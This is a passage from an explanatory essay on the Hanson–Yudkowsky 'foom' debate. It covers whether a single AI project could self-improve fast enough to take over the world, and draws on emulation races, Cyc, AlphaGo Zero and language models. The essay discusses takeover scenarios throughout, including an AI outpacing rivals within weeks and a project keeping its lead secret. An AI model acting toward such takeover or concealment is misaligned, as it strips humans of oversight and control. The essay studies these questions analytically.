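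The objection works for one engineer but is much weaker for a million. Renting out a million engineers would drive down their price, so the leader would lose little by keeping most of them for itself. It could also refuse to rent any to its rivals. Shulman pointed out that selling the technology itself might reveal a design that was most valuable while nobody else had it. He also doubted that lenders would feel safe if the borrower might soon be too powerful for a court to control.

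Miller expected people to see emulation coming. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours, enough to demonstrate an emulation that ran at a tenth of human speed. It would be useless as a worker, but everyone would know that cheap ones were on the way. Governments might then spend trillions of dollars racing to develop them. Miller thought the United States and China could fall into a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer to slow down for safety but each does better by taking risks, whatever the other does. His scenario makes a surprise takeover less likely, because rivals have years of warning, but it also raises the risk of a reckless race.

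Hanson complained that Miller and Shulman assumed everyone would behave as if they were in a total war. People can describe any big new technology that way, and a total war, he wrote, "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists." He would rather have competitors buy shares in one another. Shulman replied that he didn't think peace was impossible and would prefer treaties backed by inspections. Hanson was right that a race isn't inevitable, but by his own reasoning a powerful government could start one just by expecting it.

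Yudkowsky thought expectations would matter if sharing technology kept everyone roughly level, because refusing to share could then produce the winner that people feared. But a powerful enough discovery would let whoever made it take over, however peaceful everyone had been beforehand. He thought AI was probably such a discovery. Hanson said he would need a very good argument to believe this. He had responded similarly when Yudkowsky compared slow fooms to investment opportunities. If a foom was slow enough for others to invest in, nobody would have to rely on the AI being friendly.

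### How close are the leading labs?

Brain emulation now looks less likely to come first, as Astral Codex Ten notes, because machine learning has advanced much faster. But developers can copy a trained model as easily as Hanson's companies could copy an emulation, so the question of how far a leader could get ahead is much the same.

So far the leading AI projects have stayed close together, and the best open-weight models are only months behind them. That lag fits Hanson's expectation that a leader would be no more than about a year ahead.

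Comparisons of public models can miss a lead, however, because the leading labs have stronger models than the ones they sell. Even METR's study of Anthropic gives outsiders only a partial view, because the company redacted much of the evidence. Companies also don't have to publish how they train their models, so if one lab found a much better method and kept it secret, its rivals might not know it was ahead.

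Yudkowsky expected foom to start once an AI could keep improving itself without much human help, so close competition today doesn't settle what would happen after that point. He thought an AI would reach it by the time it could write its own textbook on AI theory, and probably well before. He allowed that programmers might push AI forward fairly smoothly until then, though he thought this less likely. As long as labs depend on outside people and suppliers, they are in something like Engelbart's position and should find it hard to pull ahead.

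Beyond the threshold, even a small lead could matter a lot. If two labs are four months apart and their models' abilities double every year, the leader's models are about 26% more capable. If abilities double every week, the leader's models are more than 100,000 times more capable, unless the other lab can copy its method first.

Yudkowsky didn't insist on a doubling time of a week, and near the end of the debate he said that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if people noticed it after one year, they would have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought a project might keep its secret for two years, since others had done so before. But a rival four months behind wouldn't need the secret if it could reach the threshold by itself. To stay alone for two years, the leader would need a method that nobody else could find in that time, or a way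 to stop rivals.

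## Does intelligence come from a few deep insights or from a mass of knowledge?

Whether one team could find a method that nobody else has depends partly on where intelligence comes from. If it comes mainly from architecture, as Yudkowsky thought, a team with one deep insight could build a machine that learned everything else faster than its rivals' machines. If it comes mainly from content, as Hanson thought, a single insight would bring only limited progress, because people gather knowledge and skills slowly and in many places.

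If Hanson was right that intelligence comes mostly from a mass of knowledge, a foom looks much less likely, but only if a machine must also gather that knowledge slowly. Humanity took centuries to fill its libraries, and a machine that could read and understand them might learn what they contain much faster.

### Eurisko and Cyc

In the 1980s the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could modify itself. It improved for a while and then stopped finding improvements. Hanson and Yudkowsky both admired it, and in 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. He thought it had stalled because it lacked insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat thought it had stalled because it knew too little.

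Lenat therefore moved on to Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a formal language that a computer could reason with. He hoped Cyc would eventually know enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. In 1993 he and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that researchers could get only so far by adjusting a program's design, and that "sooner or later, someone has to bite the Content bullet."

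When Yudkowsky remarked in passing that Lenat was "wasting his life on Cyc," Hanson replied with a post called "I Heart Cyc." He argued that anyone who thought Lenat had built the best AI ever should take seriously what Lenat believed he had learned from it. Hanson conceded that Cyc held only a small fraction of common sense and so gave little hope of human-level AI any time soon, but he said no other source came close to it in size. If knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, Hanson argued, serious AI projects should import Cyc's knowledge, whatever their own design.

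Yudkowsky replied that Cyc had hardly any knowledge to import. He proposed a test in which someone replaces every English name in a program with a random string and then checks what the program can still do. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would play just as well. Cyc might still count, but its entry for the capital of France would link two meaningless strings by a third. He said he would not fear Cyc even if a million programmers worked on it with a computer the size of a moon.

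Hanson objected that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation. It would, but the person would still recognize Paris in a photograph and could learn the new word for it. Yudkowsky had found a real weakness in how Lenat's staff stored knowledge, but this doesn't show that an AI could manage with less knowledge. In his last reply, Hanson said more modestly that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best weak ability to start from, and that surely nobody knew yet.

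### Minds and cities

In a February 2010 post, Hanson compared minds with cities. The land around New York was worth about $28 trillion in 2006, not counting the buildings. People pay so much because of the other people they expect to find there, and nobody understands in any depth how this works. Hanson imagined a group of geniuses who discover a deep theory of cities, design one so good that everybody moves in, and spend the profits on a war machine that enslaves the rest of us. He wrote that nobody worries about this because nobody believes in such a theory. Cities work well when a great many details are right, and he thought minds were similar, with so many interdependent parts that nobody could know enough to manage a vast redesign.

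Yudkowsky later answered that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job. The comparison with New York is also flawed because much of the city's value comes from people wanting to be where others already are. A better city in the desert would start out empty and might stay that way. A better mind has to learn things, but it can do that without attracting residents. Unlike New York, it can also be copied once engineers have built it.

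### The Jane Street debate

The two men argued the point in person at Jane Street on Wednesday 29 June 2011. (An online wiki gives the date as Wednesday 30 June, but the 30th was a Thursday.) The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against.

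Yudkowsky described his scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement." In it, a small team would add some deep insights of its own to published research and build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He guessed that the field needed about ten more insights on the scale of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He said the number was definitely not one or a thousand, and probably not a hundred.

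His evidence came mainly from biology. By his figures, the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of it junk, and some 30,000 genes have to specify the whole body as well as the brain. Humans and chimpanzees separated only about five million years ago, which he thought was too little time for evolution to build much complicated new machinery. Yet chimpanzees do no science, even though they know things we don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch. He concluded that a small improvement in architecture can outweigh a great deal of content.

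The size of the genome limits how complicated a brain's starting design can be, but not how much the brain must learn before it is useful. A newborn baby with all the right genes can't do science. Hanson thought humans had pulled ahead because language let them pass on what they learned, so that knowledge built up over generations. He granted that something important had changed between chimpanzees and humans, but he wanted to know how many more changes like it remained. He said the rest of us would still outcompete a few people with better brains left in a forest, because of everything our society has accumulated.

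Yudkowsky asked why nobody could raise a chimpanzee to be a scientist. Hanson replied that most animals refuse to take orders, and that chimpanzees might lack social skills more than intelligence. When asked whether a domesticated chimpanzee would make a good scientist, Hanson got a laugh by saying that plenty of laboratory jobs don't need much intelligence, but he didn't answer the question.

Hanson's argument from the history of technology was stronger. Locomotives, for example, became faster and more efficient through many small improvements. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he had also found that older colleagues saw most "new" architectures as old ones with new names. Yudkowsky pointed out that Lenat had been adding knowledge to Cyc for years and it still hadn't taken off, which was at least weak evidence against Lenat's theory. Hanson replied that Cyc apparently didn't know enough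 yet. Neither he nor Lenat could say how much would be enough, so it was unclear what result would have changed his mind.

Yudkowsky complained that Hanson kept switching between two claims. One was that no machine could produce knowledge vastly faster than people do. The other was that such machines were possible but many teams would build them at about the same time. Hanson was mostly defending the second. He doubted that one team in a basement would have something all the other teams lacked.

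Hanson allowed one exception, brain emulation. An almost finished emulation is useless, so the first team to get one working would go straight from nothing to a complete human mind, including its knowledge. If computers were cheap by then, the team could run a great many copies at once, but Hanson thought computers would more likely still be expensive.

Before the debate, the audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40. Afterward it favored Hanson by 33 to 32. Hanson won because he lost fewer votes than Yudkowsky, and many people ended up undecided. Four days later, Hanson wrote that people could probably learn little about him from the result, since contrarians usually win such debates.

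In the same post he reduced the dispute to how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights about thinking are. He wrote that a foom would require one team to find such an insight and build an AI that could search for more of them better than all the other teams combined. The AI would use each new insight to redesign itself, until it was so good at learning that it could start out knowing almost nothing and overtake the rest of the world within weeks. Hanson didn't count chip speed or the ability of programs to edit themselves as an advantage, because every team would have those. He expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources."

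### AlphaGo Zero

Hanson made the argument more concrete in 2014, after reading *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated a takeover by a single AI project as a serious possibility. Hanson argued that "intelligence" was just a name for being good at many mental tasks, and that most tasks needed many separate mental modules. A much more intelligent machine would need better versions of thousands of them, which he thought was far more than one project could produce. He imagined someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging one by himself and waving it at a terrified crowd.

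This argument is strong if engineers have to build each module, but much weaker if a single learning method can produce them. In October 2017, AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind that plays the board game Go, suggested that this might be possible. It learned entirely by playing against itself. After three days it was better than any human, and it went on to become the strongest version of AlphaGo. It was also simpler, with one neural network (a program that learns by adjusting a large set of numbers) where the earlier version had two, one for suggesting moves and another for judging positions.

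Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side because DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and got a better player. He also noted that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, and no program had needed to rewrite itself. He admitted that he hadn't expected this and would have lost money betting against it.

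Hanson replied that people had long had simple, general tools with superhuman abilities, such as programs for sorting lists or fitting lines to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero a fine addition, but doubted that any handful of such tools would be enough to build an AI that could do most of the work in an economy. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and the details matter more than the overall design. He thought the best evidence would come from looking at how complicated broadly capable systems are, starting with the human brain.

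Go also suited DeepMind's method unusually well. The rules are complete, a computer can play enormous numbers of games against itself, and the winner is always clear. A program can't discover a drug's side effects by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero therefore showed that a good learning method can replace human knowledge where a program can practice extensively and success is easy to measure. Yudkowsky expected this objection, and he wanted Hanson's side to admit that making it meant assuming an AI couldn't quickly absorb the facts about the world that people had collected over centuries.

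A reader of the exchange suggested that a trend over many years would be a better test than any single program. If AI systems kept becoming more capable without becoming more complicated, that would favor Yudkowsky.

### What language models changed

Yudkowsky has done well by that test. A large language model starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The program that trains it can be quite short, and the same general design can learn to translate, write software and answer legal questions without a separate module for each. In 2020, after OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote a working app from a brief description, Yudkowsky called the trend a substantial victory over Hanson.

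Yudkowsky went further in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an online conversation from September 2021. He said that reality had turned out to lie beyond his own end of the spectrum between himself and Hanson. He had been very unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalize, and by how fast such systems improved with more computing power.

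That surprise also weakened the part of his old case that relied on an AI improving itself. He now thought AI might reach human level, or somewhat beyond, without improving itself, and that the world might then spend a while with such systems before a foom began. He wasn't sure this period would help anyone, and in 2025 he published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Much about language models also supports Hanson's view. Even the best-designed model can't do anything without training data. It becomes useful by absorbing a large part of what people have written, which is far more than Lenat's staff could have typed. Lenat's idea that a system learns faster the more it knows also looks sound, because a trained model can often learn a new task from a few examples and an untrained one can't.

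Lenat was wrong that people would have to translate knowledge into logic for an AI to use it, and developers didn't build large language models on Cyc. These models handle words as arbitrary numbers from the start, so their abilities can't depend on a programmer's choice of suggestive English names. They pass something close to Yudkowsky's test, but they do it by taking in far more content than Cyc ever did.

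Neither man predicted this combination. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky said he didn't think AI was a matter of "throw warm computers at the problem," and he expected progress to come from a few bright researchers who understood intelligence better. Even in 2021 he thought GPT-3 didn't scale and a human-level AI would look more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays games. Hanson was right about the importance of content and computing power, but he expected the content to come in many pieces from many companies. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That forecast is hard to believe now that AI systems do part of the work of building their successors.

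The most important fact about content for the foom debate may be that it is slow to create but quick to absorb. Developers can train a model in months on text that took centuries to write. Hanson had hoped that the need for content would hold a new AI back, but it has been a much smaller obstacle than he thought. But rival developers can collect most of the same text, so it doesn't give any of them much of a lead. Knowledge that nobody has written down is harder to get, because an AI has to learn it from experiments and experience, which may be slow. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, because a computer can often check the answers and a model can practice on its own, somewhat as AlphaGo Zero did.

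Hanson has remained skeptical. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), a podcast with the writer Richard Hanania, he argued that companies are already superintelligences of a kind and that they improve only slowly. "Betterness" was his old joke about intelligence, which he thought was a name for a huge range of useful abilities rather than one thing a machine could have more of. But a company can't copy its best engineer the way a developer can copy a model. Despite his doubts about foom, Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually, with rulers who probably won't be much like us, according to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*.

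### Large steps or small ones?

Even if everyone has the same content, one team could pull ahead by finding a method worth several years of ordinary progress. Hanson thinks this is unlikely. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he believes innovation consists mostly of small advances, with occasional bigger ones. He supports this partly with citation counts, which don't show large jumps in any field. Citations are a rough guide at best, since a paper can be widely cited without making any machine much more capable.

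Carl Shulman, who had argued against Hanson about emulations, was closer to him on this question. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he noted that AI Impacts had searched hard for sudden jumps in the history of technology, of which nuclear weapons were an extreme case. Software had improved more evenly on measures such as the ratings of game-playing programs. Shulman called its progress "not drastically jumpy," meaning that ten years of gains didn't arrive in a single year.

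Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer could match a year-old model with a sixth of the computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth in what models can do in recent years. If he is right, Hanson underrated new methods in 2011 when he attributed most successes in AI to cheaper hardware. But Kaplan also thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, so a clever idea alone may not take a small team very far.

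You can't tell the size of the steps from a yearly rate. Algorithms could become six times as efficient through one discovery or through 180 compounding improvements of 1% each. Shulman's fairly smooth curves suggest many small steps, but curves for a whole industry can hide large ones. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. It was about as close as the field has come to the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind, but it didn't leave Google far ahead, because the researchers published it for everyone else to use.
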